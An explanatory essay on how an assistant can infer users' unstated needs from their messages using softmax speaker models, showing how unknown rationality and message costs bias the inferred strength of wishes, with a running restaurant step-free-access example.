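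Knowing a speaker's goals also makes it possible to tell whether tiredness has lowered their α or raised their costs. If it halves α, both log-odds shrink by half, and the speakers in this example send the longer message 62% and 43% of the time. If it doubles the cost instead, the rates are 50% and 17%. Lowering α moves both rates towards 50%, whereas raising the cost reduces both. An assistant that has a user's requests but no record of what the user wanted can't make this comparison.

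### How economists fix the unit

Economists used softmax choice rules, which they call logit models, long before anyone applied them to messages. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists and machine learning researchers separately developed similar mathematics for inferring preferences from behaviour, and ran into the same problem, that many reward functions explain the same choices.

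The two fields can explain the randomness differently. In the economic explanation, the person always picks the best option, but the researcher can't see some of their reasons. If those hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look exactly like those of a softmax speaker, and a higher α means the hidden reasons are smaller. A user who occasionally adds unnecessary detail might be careless, or might once have had a bad experience that the assistant knows nothing about, and either could appear as a low α in the same formula.

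Utility in these models has no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose one. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice and set the randomness to 1. For travel choices, Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that the researcher can instead fix the weight on money and estimate the randomness. The model fits equally well either way, and it gives the same value in pounds for an hour of travel time, because that value is a ratio of two weights and the unit cancels.

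Ratios can be recovered for speakers too. If the gains in the example above carry an unknown common weight w, the two equations give αw = 2 and αΔC = 1 instead of α = 2 and ΔC = 0.5. If the cost is entirely typing time and the longer message takes five extra seconds, a second of typing counts for 0.2 and a nat of understanding for 2, so the speaker would type for up to ten seconds to gain one nat. This limit is useful to know about a user and doesn't depend on the unit.

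A modeller can set α = 1 for every user without making the predictions for any of them worse. But using the resulting weights to judge whether one user cares more than another assumes that they all choose equally carefully, and the normalisation doesn't establish that. Hess gives a similar warning about income. A model in which income changes how much people mind paying differs from one in which income changes the scale of everything at once, because in the second model income can't affect what people would pay to save time.

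Hess (2026) adds in *Nested logit* that a model has only one unit to fix, however many stages the choice has. A nested logit model groups similar options, and it applies easily to messages. For example, a user might decide whether to mention step-free access and then how to word it, with a different degree of randomness at each stage. Fixing one of the two is a convention, but fixing both restricts the model. The plain speaker model fixes both at the same value, so its predictions depend on how many wordings the designer lists. In the restaurant example with α = 1 and no costs, a user with goal B sends the short request 17% of the time. If the designer adds a second wording of the long request with the same meaning, this falls to 9%, although nothing about the user has changed. Listing m equivalent wordings affects whether the user mentions the need as much as cutting the cost of the long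 request by (log m)/α would.

### What Bayesian inference does with equivalent settings

An assistant could infer the goal, the cost and α together, starting with prior probabilities for all three, instead of fixing any of them. If the messages can't separate them, the data narrow the possibilities to a set of equivalent settings, and the relative probabilities within that set depend only on the priors.

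Take the regular customer who mentions step-free access in 40% of bookings, and suppose the assistant knows that α = 2. It considers a strong wish (w = 3) and a mild one (w = 0.5) equally likely at first. After many bookings it has effectively learned that ΔC is 5.03 if the wish is strong and 1.01 if the wish is mild. Its conclusion about the wish then depends on which of those costs seemed more plausible beforehand. With an exponential prior on ΔC, under which smaller costs are always more probable, the results are:

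| Average ΔC expected beforehand | Probability of a mild wish after unlimited bookings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 69% |

The probability of a mild wish has risen from 50% in every row, and it stabilizes as bookings accumulate. The assistant has learned how often the customer mentions step-free access, and the prior on cost converted that frequency into an estimate of how much the customer wants it. A developer could easily think the assistant had learned the strength of the wish from the messages alone. Rerunning the inference with a different cost prior would reveal the mistake, and developers should do this before they trust such a result.

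The prior can still be legitimate. If the expected cost comes from timing real people as they type, it is evidence, and the 88% may be a reasonable conclusion. But that evidence is about typing, and the customer's own bookings haven't confirmed it.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this situation to two theories of physics that make identical predictions. It doesn't matter for prediction which theory is more probable. The same is true when predicting a customer's next message, but booking the table depends on how strongly the customer wants to avoid steps. A customer with a strong wish would prefer a worse restaurant without steps, while one with a mild wish might not.

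### Armstrong and Mindermann's general result

All the equivalences so far keep the exponential choice rule and vary its inputs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the rule. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. Behaviour alone then cannot rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

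Their argument also applies to a speaker who chooses the opposite of what they want. If a planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward. In the speaker model, this is the change of unit with k = −1. Reversing the signs of V, C and α leaves α[V − C] unchanged, but the new values describe a user who wants to be misunderstood, enjoys typing and reliably picks the message that serves them worst. The model excludes this user by requiring α to be positive, an assumption that almost everyone would accept but that no number of messages could establish.

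Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour picks out the wrong explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so no pair that produces the behaviour can be much simpler than it. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour, such as those that describe a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed script, or a person whose only desire is to do exactly what they do. The reversed version of any sensible pair is also about as simple as the original, since reversing two signs takes very little code.

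For the remaining step, they conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they give supporting reasons. A sensible explanation has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They cite an experiment in which the amount people were willing to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include the reason the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that this information goes beyond the behaviour and makes the explanation longer.

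Critics reply that a sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest one available, because people's behaviour may really come from pursuing goals imperfectly. They add that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, since a law that lists every event would also "explain" them all, yet that preference has served physics well. Defenders answer that physicists can succeed by predicting events, whereas someone who wants to help a person needs to separate what the person wants from their mistakes, and two ways of separating them can predict behaviour equally well.

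The critics are right that the conjecture about complexity is unproven. Their reply is weaker against the reversed pair, whose code differs so little from the original's that the choice of programming language could decide which one is shorter. The basic result, that every reward has a planner that fits it, doesn't depend on simplicity.

For messages, the speaker model already assumes much more than simplicity. It assumes that speakers prefer better messages, that value is a log probability and, in the method with known goals, that α and costs carry over from one goal to another. These assumptions allowed two choice rates to yield α = 2 and ΔC = 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which goals are likely, and observation alone can't supply them. They also point out that people constantly judge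 one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since the same impossibility result applies to human observers, they conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

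## What an unstated wish reveals

Even if all these assumptions about its user are correct, an assistant still needs values for cost and rationality before it can interpret a request that leaves something out. In the restaurant example, the probability that a user who writes only "book a table" needs step-free access (goal B) ranges from far below 1% to 17%, depending on which plausible values the assistant uses.

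### Four readings of one request

One user in five has goal B. For that user the short request has weight 0.2^α and the long one has weight exp(−αΔC), so the probability of leaving the need out is the short request's share of the total:

P(short | B) = 0.2^α / [0.2^α + exp(−αΔC)]

Users who don't need step-free access (goal A) always send the short request. Bayes' rule then gives

P(B | short) = 0.2 × P(short | B) / [0.2 × P(short | B) + 0.8]

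| α | ΔC | Weight of short request | Weight of long request | Users with goal B who send the short request | P(B) after the short request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 17% | 4% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.135 | 60% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0016 | 0.00034 | 83% | 17% |

In the bottom row, for instance, 200 of every 1,000 users have goal B, and about 165 of them send the short request. All 800 users with goal A send it too. The assistant receives about 965 short requests, and about 17% of them come from people who need step-free access.

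If the extra words cost nothing, raising α from 1 to 4 makes B 100 times less likely. If they cost 2, the same change raises the probability of B from 13% to 17%.

### Where the effect of rationality reverses

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by 0.2^α shows why:

P(short | B) = 1 / [1 + exp(α(log 5 − ΔC))]

Stating the need raises the literal listener's probability of B from 0.2 to 1, a gain of log 5, or 1.61 nats. A more rational user makes the better choice more reliably. If the extra words cost less than 1.61 nats, the better choice is to state the need, so greater rationality makes silence stronger evidence against B. If they cost more, the better choice is to leave them out, so greater rationality makes silence weaker evidence, and P(B) moves back towards the prior of 0.2.

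At a cost of exactly 1.61, half of the users with goal B stay silent whatever their α, and P(B) is 11%. P(B) is also 11% when α = 0, because cost then has no effect. As α rises, P(B) falls towards 0 if the cost is below 1.61 and rises towards 20% if it is above. An assistant with the wrong α therefore needs to know the cost to tell whether it is overestimating or underestimating the need.

*Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) gives a general proof that a speaker prefers the shorter message when −log of the prior probability of what they leave out is smaller than the extra cost of saying it. The rationality parameter doesn't appear in this condition. The threshold would be 0.69 nats if half of all users needed step-free access, and 4.61 if one in a hundred did. With an extra cost of 2, careful users would leave out the common need and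 mention the rare one.

The reversal is easy to miss in examples without costs. Bergen and colleagues plot how a listener interprets "some of the students passed" as α rises from 0 to 10, and the probability that all of them passed falls from a third to almost nothing. Their plot sets both costs to zero. That is reasonable there because "all" takes no more effort to say than "some", but less so for a request that needs three extra words. They also show that the inference to "not all" grows stronger if speaker and listener reason about each other for further rounds. With α = 1 and no cost, a second round would lower the assistant's 4% to about 1%, so the designer also has to assume a number of rounds.

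Cremers and colleagues tested whether people leave out what their listener would guess anyway. In their story, a customer named Alex could buy a sandwich alone or add soup at a discount. They varied the discount to change how likely participants thought she was to buy both. They then told participants what she had ordered and asked them to type what she would answer if someone asked. All 72 participants who learned that she had bought both mentioned the soup. To reproduce this result, a model of a standard speaker addressing a realistic listener needed a cost of −8.9 for mentioning the soup, as if typing the extra words were a large benefit. Cremers and colleagues call the fitted values implausible.

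Silence is good evidence against the model's prediction when someone has asked a direct question. Alex's order included the soup, so an answer without it would have been incomplete. But nobody has asked the restaurant user about access. One of the two models that best fitted the experiment allows for this difference, since its speakers may leave something out either because it is false or because it isn't relevant to the question they are answering. A user who leaves the box empty when a booking form asks about access needs gives much stronger evidence than one who only says "book a table".

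### Different speakers, the same conclusion

Several kinds of user would justify the 13% in the table. For P(B) to be 13%, users with goal B must send the short request 59.6% of the time. The log-odds of the short request over the long one are then log(0.596/0.404) = 0.391, and the model sets these equal to α(ΔC − log 5). Solving for the cost gives

ΔC = log 5 + 0.391/α

A careless user (α = 0.5) fits if the extra words cost 2.39, a user with α = 1 if they cost 2, and a careful one (α = 4) if they cost 1.71. As α grows, the required cost falls toward 1.61 but never reaches it. Every other conclusion between 0 and 20% has its own curve of α and cost values that lead to it. For example, an assistant could reach 4% by assuming α = 1 and no cost, or α = 4 and a cost of 1.21.

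Users on the same curve send the same messages equally often, so we can't tell them apart by observing more bookings under the same conditions. But they would respond differently if the conditions changed. If typing on a phone adds 1 to the cost, P(B) rises from 13% for both users to 15% for the careless one and nearly 20% for the careful one.

### How common the need is

All these calculations assume that one user in five needs step-free access. A developer might try to get that figure from past requests. Suppose 8% of users mention step-free access:

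| Users who need it | Of those, how many say so | Users who mention it | Silent users who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 35% |

Among 1,000 users, 80 mention needing step-free access and 920 don't. If 10% of all users need it, only 20 of the silent ones do. If 40% need it, 320 of the silent ones do, and an assistant that ignored this unstated need would risk sending about a third of the silent users to restaurants they can't enter.

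We can infer only the product of the two rates from the requests. Ten thousand users would let us estimate the 8% to within about half a percentage point, and a million to within a twentieth of a point, but both rows of the table would still fit perfectly. A population in which everyone needs step-free access and 8% say so would fit too. If nobody asks for step-free access without needing it, the logs show that at least 8% need it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which studies reports of harm, doesn't assume that every report is true. Inferring how often harm occurs then requires estimates of, or assumptions about, both true and false reporting.

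Even if we know α and the cost, we may not be able to work out how many users have a need from how many mention it. The speaker model does link how common a need is to how often users who have it say so, because a user gains less by stating a more common need. But with α = 4 and ΔC = 1.5, the model predicts that 8% of users will mention the need whether 8.1% have it and nearly all of them say so, or 28% have it and 28% of those say so. In the second case, fewer of the users who have the need state it because they expect the listener to consider it likely already.

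City governments have the same difficulty with reports of problems such as fallen trees. A quiet neighbourhood may have few problems, or residents who rarely report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a city can't distinguish these explanations using the reports alone if it discards duplicates. Tracking reports over time doesn't necessarily help either. Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, prove for a standard type of epidemic model that even a constant level of under-reporting can stay hidden, despite the nonlinear growth of epidemics. Finding the true rate requires other data, such as a large random sample of the population.

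Liu and colleagues found that duplicate reports can supply the missing information. The first report shows that an incident exists, and the rate at which further reports arrive shows how readily residents report it. In New York, residents reported incidents in downtown Manhattan at three times the rate of similar incidents in Queens.

A booking service could try something similar by linking each user's requests. A user's first mention of step-free access shows that they need it, and the share of their later bookings that mention it estimates how often people with the need say so. If the need is permanent and users decide separately for each booking whether to mention it, that share would be 80% in one row of the table and 20% in the other. The method would fail if users stopped mentioning the need because they assumed it was already on file, and it would miss users who never mention it.

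Another option is to assume that some characteristic affects the need but not people's willingness to state it. A developer might assume this about age and attribute any difference between age groups to the need. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) makes a similar assumption about hospital records of violent injuries, letting the injury rate depend on age and sex but the chance of inpatient care depend on sex alone. Its model still needed further constraints to separate the two rates. Such assumptions have to come from knowledge of the subject. If older users are also more reluctant to mention mobility problems, the developer's estimate will be wrong, and the developer won't be able to detect the error from the logs.

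### When context settles the matter

An obvious objection is that people rarely interpret a request in isolation. A restaurant that has served a customer for years knows whether they use a wheelchair, and has no need to estimate α. This is often right. Suppose the user's profile mentions a wheelchair, which raises the prior probability of goal B to 90%. (They may be booking for someone else.) What the assistant should conclude from "book a table" then depends on whether the user knows that it has this information:

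| α | ΔC | P(B) if both know | P(B) if only the assistant knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81% | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 89% | 84% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% | 88% |

If the user and the assistant both know the context, it changes the value of the message as well as the prior. The user imagines a listener who already considers the need 90% likely, so stating it gains only 0.11 nats. Leaving it out is nearly as good, so silence is weak evidence against the need. The assistant should book a step-free table under all four settings, so its uncertainty about the user's cost and rationality hardly matters.

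If only the assistant knows the context, it changes the assistant's prior but not the value of the message to the user. The user imagines a listener who gives a 20% chance that they need step-free access, so they would expect to gain 1.61 nats by mentioning it. A careful user who finds the extra words effortless would have included them, so their silence suggests that they don't need step-free access this time. If the extra words have a cost of 2, the same silence is very weak evidence. Although the assistant has learned something important about the user, its probability that they need step-free access, P(B), now ranges from 1.4% to 88% depending on what it assumes about them.

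An assistant may not know which background the user had in mind. Cremers and colleagues discuss a model in which the listener infers the background along with the speaker's meaning. It was one of the two models that best fitted their experiment, but they question whether it offers more than the standard model would with priors chosen to match the data. An assistant that inferred the background too could have the same problem, because it would have one more way to explain any given message.

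Users can also overestimate what an assistant knows. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) describes a user who asks a database "What products do we sell?" and expects a list of names. The system is more likely to show every column of the sales table, and the user doesn't know that they needed to rule this out. Human experts don't always have enough context either. Of 2,459 conversations in which people asked specialists for database queries, 31.9% contained a request that needed clarification.

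An assistant may also miss context that would settle what the user wants. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 AI models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements that the models could discover by exploring. In one type of task, a user with impaired vision asks for help setting up a video call, and the assistant should also turn on larger text and voice guidance. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The test included only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the result shows that assistants can miss answers available in the context, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

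When the context consists of other people's messages, it has the same gaps. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains more generally that how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. An assistant that learned about diners from their written requests could conclude that 8% need step-free access when 40% do. Using 8% as its prior would hide the original ambiguity without resolving it.

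In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions put to AI research agents. The agents' searches then drew less on the user's words and more on knowledge from training, and their reports met fewer of the original requirements. To choose realistic details to remove, Wen and colleagues had examined 203 conversations in which researchers reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. We can't infer from them how often people leave things out, because only reworded questions were selected. Some of the researchers may also have discovered what they wanted only by reading the answer, in which case their first question didn't conceal a wish.

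Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish speakers who omit a detail because they expect the listener to fill it in from those who would accept any outcome. Good shared context makes it harder to tell them apart by their words, because it gives people who care about a detail less reason to mention it. A regular customer may write "book a table" because they trust the assistant to remember the wheelchair, or because they are dining with friends and don't need step-free access tonight. Unless the assistant asks which is true, it has to rely on what it knew before the message.

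## How wrong costs or rationality bias the inferred goal

An assistant may guess wrongly how much effort a regular customer's messages take, or how carefully the customer writes. If it treats that guess as fixed, it will settle on a wrong estimate of how strongly the customer wants something, even with many messages to learn from. Further bookings will only make it more certain of that estimate.

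### The estimate an assistant converges on

Suppose a customer wants step-free access on every visit. Let w be the strength of the wish, which here means the whole gain in message value from stating it, and let C be the extra cost of stating it (ΔC in earlier formulas). The log-odds that the customer states the wish are

α(w − C)

The difference w − C is the net benefit of mentioning step-free access. If w = 3, C = 2 and α = 1, the log-odds of mentioning it are 1, so the customer does so in 73% of bookings.

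The assistant doesn't know w. Its designers have given it a cost, Ĉ, and a rationality parameter, α̂, and it looks for the strength ŵ that best explains the bookings. (A hat marks a value that the assistant assumes or estimates.) For any candidate strength, its speaker model predicts log-odds of α̂(ŵ − Ĉ). As bookings accumulate, the share that mention step-free access approaches 73%, and only one candidate predicts exactly that share. The assistant converges on that candidate, as long as its prior gave it some chance. Setting the predicted log-odds equal to the true ones gives

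α̂(ŵ − Ĉ) = α(w − C)

and so

ŵ = Ĉ + (α/α̂)(w − C)

Since w equals C + (w − C), subtracting it from ŵ splits the error into two parts:

ŵ − w = (Ĉ − C) + (α/α̂ − 1)(w − C)

Here Ĉ − C is the error from the wrong cost, and (α/α̂ − 1)(w − C) is the error from the wrong rationality parameter. For the customer above, whose true w is 3:

| Assumed cost (Ĉ) | Assumed rationality (α̂) | Error from cost | Error from rationality | Estimate (ŵ) |
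|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 3 |

A mistake about cost causes an equally large mistake in the estimated strength of the wish. If the assistant underestimates how hard it is to mention step-free access, it attributes the missing 27% of mentions to a weaker wish. The size of this error doesn't depend on how strong the wish is or how carefully the customer writes.

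A wrong assumption about rationality scales the estimated net benefit up or down, so whether the wish looks too strong or too weak depends on whether it was worth stating. The customer in the table usually states the wish, and assuming α̂ = 2 makes it look weaker than it is. Another customer with w = 1 and the same cost would state it only 27% of the time. Here α̂ = 2 gives an estimate of 1.5, which is too high, and α̂ = 0.5 gives 0, which is too low. Overestimating rationality pulls every estimate towards Ĉ. In the extreme case, the assistant assumes that the customer chooses almost perfectly. A perfect chooser who states a wish only some of the time must be indifferent between stating it and not, so the assistant concludes that the wish is worth almost exactly what it costs to state.

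In the bottom row of the table, two wrong assumptions produce the right answer. A developer who tested the assistant on only this wish would find no error. But for a stronger wish (w = 5) with the same cost, it would infer 7.

The simplest assumption is that extra words cost nothing (Ĉ = 0). The assistant then infers a negative strength for any wish that the customer states less than half the time, as if the customer would rather the assistant didn't know about it. If designers forbid negative values, the estimate stops at zero and the assistant concludes that the customer doesn't care.

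### More data, same error

After 100 bookings, an assistant that assumes a cost of 1 would typically have a 95% interval for w of about 1.6 to 2.4, which excludes the true value of 3. After 10,000 bookings, the interval would narrow to about 1.96 to 2.04. The assistant cannot detect its mistake from the bookings, because every row of the table predicts the same 73%.

Overestimating rationality also makes the assistant overconfident. The uncertainty in ŵ equals the uncertainty in the observed log-odds divided by α̂, so doubling α̂ halves the width of the interval around an estimate that is already wrong.

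### When the weaker wish looks stronger

An assistant often has to choose between wishes. Suppose the customer would also like a table by the window. They want this less than step-free access (w = 2.5), but it is much easier to mention (C = 0.5), perhaps because they find it awkward to bring up their mobility. The net benefit of stating the wish is 1 for step-free access and 2 for the window, so the customer mentions step-free access 73% of the time and the window 88% of the time.

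| Assumptions | Step-free access | Window table |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 2.5 |
| Cost of 1 for both, α̂ = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct costs, α̂ = 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct costs, α̂ = 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

An assistant that assumes equal costs ranks the two wishes in the wrong order. If it can meet only one, it will book the window table up a flight of stairs.

The reversal can happen even when both costs are known exactly. The estimates are then 2 + (α/α̂) for step-free access and 0.5 + 2(α/α̂) for the window. The window's estimate is larger whenever α/α̂ is above 1.5, or equivalently, whenever α̂ is below two thirds of the true α. Underestimating rationality magnifies net benefits, and the window has the larger net benefit because it is so easy to mention.

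Overestimating rationality can't reverse the order of this pair, but it can reverse others. Suppose the stronger wish is also easier to state, with w = 3 and C = 0.5, and the weaker wish has w = 2.5 and C = 1.5. Any α̂ above 1.5 times the true α then makes the weaker wish seem stronger. At α̂ = 2, the estimated w is 1.75 for the stronger wish and 2 for the weaker one.

If neither wish cost anything to state, and the assistant knew this, the formula would reduce to ŵ = (α/α̂)w. A wrong α̂ would then rescale the estimates without changing their order. The order also stays the same if both wishes cost the same and the assistant knows this, even if it has the wrong figure for the cost. The risk of reversal therefore comes from wishes that differ in how hard they are to state, so embarrassing or complicated needs are likely to be undervalued.

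The same calculation applies when two customers want the same thing. If a restaurant has only one step-free table and an assistant assumes that everyone finds it equally easy to ask, the table may go to a customer who asks readily instead of one who needs it more.

### Experiments on misjudged rationality

Researchers have tested what happens when an AI has the wrong model of a person, though more often with actions than with messages. None of the experiments described below varies the cost of an utterance, so the support for the formula's cost term comes from algebra and from the assumption that people choose messages as the speaker model describes.

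The most direct tests concern rationality. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people guiding a robot around a grid whose colored squares had different rewards. A person could demonstrate a route, choose the better of two routes, or stop the robot partway. One version of the robot always assumed a rationality parameter of 1. Another first estimated the parameter from 20 responses to rewards it already knew. Each version then inferred an unknown reward from five new responses.

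When the simulated people made many mistakes, the robot that used an estimated rationality parameter did much better than the one that assumed a value of 1, and about as well as a robot given the true value. Overestimating rationality did more harm than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the low side when unsure. In support, they prove that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the robot's model assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises.

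With w = 3 and C = 2, a customer who leaves out step-free access is making a mistake. A model with the correct α of 1 gives this omission a probability of 27%, while a model with α̂ = 5 gives it 0.7%. An assistant using the second model would therefore treat one careless booking as strong evidence that the wish is weaker than 3.

The advice to err on the low side seems to conflict with the first table, where halving α produced a bigger error than doubling it. The results differ partly because of the amount of data. With five responses, the main danger is overreacting to a single mistake, and a low α̂ reduces that danger. The feedback in these simulations also had no cost. When a simulated person compared two routes, doubling the assumed rationality and halving every reward would have predicted the same choices, so a wrong value had no lasting effect on which route came out best, provided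 the robot considered the halved rewards possible. This no longer holds when costs differ. If an assistant has a long record of requests that differ in cost, neither overestimating nor underestimating α is safe.

In the one test here that varies assumed rationality on real people's messages, by contrast, underestimating rationality lowered earnings more than overestimating it. In the mushroom experiment, Sumers and colleagues reran their listeners with every whole-number value from 1 to 10 for the speaker's rationality. The listener that inferred the speaker's horizon earned an average of 0.94 at a value of 3, 0.85 at 1 and 0.91 at 10. Low values probably did more harm because a listener that expects near-random messages learns little from each one. At all ten values, this listener still earned more than the literal listener, which averaged 0.79. A value of 3 earned the most on these same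 messages, but it may not be the participants' true α.

### Why a fitted rationality can't stand in for cost

Real people don't make purely random mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, such as caring too little about the future, but still had the robot model them with a fitted rationality parameter. Fitting the parameter helped with shortsighted people and with people who fixated on the most intense moments of an experience, but not with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one given the exact bias. For extremely shortsighted people, the fitted model reproduced the behavior closely, but so did models with other rewards, so the robot couldn't identify the right one.

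They then tried the method on seven volunteers. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and the robot used four of the rewards to estimate their rationality before inferring the fifth. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately hard to use. Estimating rationality improved the robot's inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people got nearly right. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a robot that overestimates how rational people's demonstrations are requests too many of them. These results are only suggestive, since the study had just seven people.

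The study represents difficult feedback as noisy feedback, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the time and mental effort of responding. That may be reasonable for someone steering across slippery squares, who has to finish the route. But a person who finds a message difficult can leave it out, and a low rationality parameter represents that cost poorly.

Suppose an assistant assumes that speaking has no cost and fits α̂ to a customer whose wish it knows. The customer has w = 3, C = 2 and α = 1, so the log-odds are 1, and the assistant needs α̂ = 1/3 to reproduce them. With this α̂, the assistant would infer a wish of w = 3 correctly, but at the same cost it would infer 6 when w = 4 and −3 when w = 1. The error grows by 2 for every 1 that w differs from 3. If the assistant used the correct α but still ignored the cost, every estimate would be too low by 2, so the fitted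 α̂ gives a larger error for wishes weaker than 2 or stronger than 4. A second known wish of a different strength would show that the model is wrong, because no single α̂ could fit both.

### People who are still learning

The assistant's error can also change over time. A new user might have w = 3 and C = 2, with an α that rises from 0.5 to 2 as they get used to writing requests. They would state the wish 62% of the time at first and 88% later. An assistant that knows the cost but assumes α = 1 would estimate w at 2.5 early on and 4 later, and wrongly conclude that the user had come to care more about step-free access.

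In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which people don't yet know what they like. Their example is a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They prove results about what an observer can infer from such a person's actions.

If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest action. But it isn't guaranteed to learn how much the person values each option, because for any method of inference there is some such person for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. If the person follows a softmax rule based on estimates that converge on the truth, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the person takes each action, though the method for doing so uses the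 person's actual rationality parameter. These theorems are about actions and don't include messages or utterance costs, but they suggest that an assistant could learn which table to book long before it learns how much its user would give up to get it.

### Misjudging what the speaker is trying to do

An assistant can be right about a speaker's costs and rationality and still misjudge the value of a message, for instance because the speaker has a different purpose than it assumes. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* tests this kind of mistake using a simulated guide with a horizon, H. The guide values a message by the reward it brings a forager in the current mushroom patch, plus H − 1 times the average reward it would bring in future patches. In the tests, the guide cared only about the current patch (H = 1), while the listener that generalized too far assumed horizons of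 up to 10.

The proposed remedy is to infer the horizon together with the preferences, r:

P(r | u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | r, H) × P(H) × P(r)

The listener starts by treating horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 as equally likely. For each possible set of preferences, it adds up how well every horizon would explain the message. If a guide with a short horizon might plausibly have sent the message, the listener generalizes less from it. In the simulations, this made the listener's conclusions more cautious and avoided the losses that come from assuming the wrong horizon.

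The simulated guide's formula also ties the horizon, H, to rationality. Total value grows with H, and the rationality parameter multiplies that total, so a listener that assumes a long horizon also assumes that the guide strongly favors the highest-value option. The later experiment with human participants divides the total by H, which removes this side effect. This may partly explain why wrong horizons did less damage there.

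In the human experiment, the listener that inferred the horizon also discounted accurate statements. Its speaker model predicted that people would exaggerate whenever that would lead the forager to a better mushroom, but participants almost always told the truth. Compared with reading messages literally, the listener therefore lost an average of 0.07 on each of 1,569 descriptions, though it gained an average of 0.42 on each of 1,203 instructions.

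The expectation of exaggeration came from earlier simulations. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compared speakers who try to give a listener accurate beliefs with speakers who try to improve the listener's next choice. The speakers focused on the next choice sent true messages only 33% to 36% of the time. Their exaggerations raised the listener's average reward in the immediate situation from 0.54 to between 1.18 and 1.28, but slightly lowered it across other situations. An assistant that took such a speaker literally would overestimate how much they cared about whatever they mentioned, while one that expected exaggeration from an honest speaker would underestimate it.

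Other kinds of evidence can reduce the damage. In the human experiment, Sumers and colleagues also used each listener's conclusions as a starting point for learning from experience. They measured the reward each listener lost, relative to perfect choices, over 25 mushrooms:

| Starting point | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| No messages | 12.14 |
| Literal listener | 10.23 |
| Horizon fixed at 1 | 9.76 |
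| Horizon fixed at 4 | 9.67 |
| Inferred horizon | 9.55 |
| Known horizon | 9.42 |

Even a listener with a poor model of the speaker did better than one that had received no messages. Listeners with fixed, inferred and known horizons differed only slightly, as we might expect once each could see for itself which mushrooms were good.

Lin and colleagues found a larger gap when they misrepresented the purpose of people's flight requests. Volunteers produced 2,568 messages in 813 games, and the researchers tested their models on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. Each model inferred a traveler's preferences, then tried to pick that person's best flight from new sets of three. Accuracy was 52.8% for a model that assumed people were only identifying a flight, 57.8% for one that assumed they were only describing their preferences, and 59.1% for one that gave the two purposes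 equal weight.

Any fixed weight is misspecified, because people's purposes vary from message to message. When Lin and colleagues used whichever of the two simpler models worked better in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. An assistant couldn't do this, since it would need to know the right answer first, but the figure gives some idea of how much accuracy equal weighting loses. None of these models includes a cost for saying more.

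### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan show that choosing the speaker model that best predicts people's messages can fail to prevent these errors. They use data from 60 people who crossed a grid, some just to score points and others knowing that a learner would watch. One robot used a model of people teaching, and the other used a model of people just trying to score. The teaching model better predicted the routes of people who were trying to teach. But the robot that used it inferred the rewards from those routes slightly less accurately than the other robot did, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

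One reason is that not everyone asked to teach did so as the model described. The model fitted only 70% of them better than the alternative did. Simulating that mixture lowered the teaching robot's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways too, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

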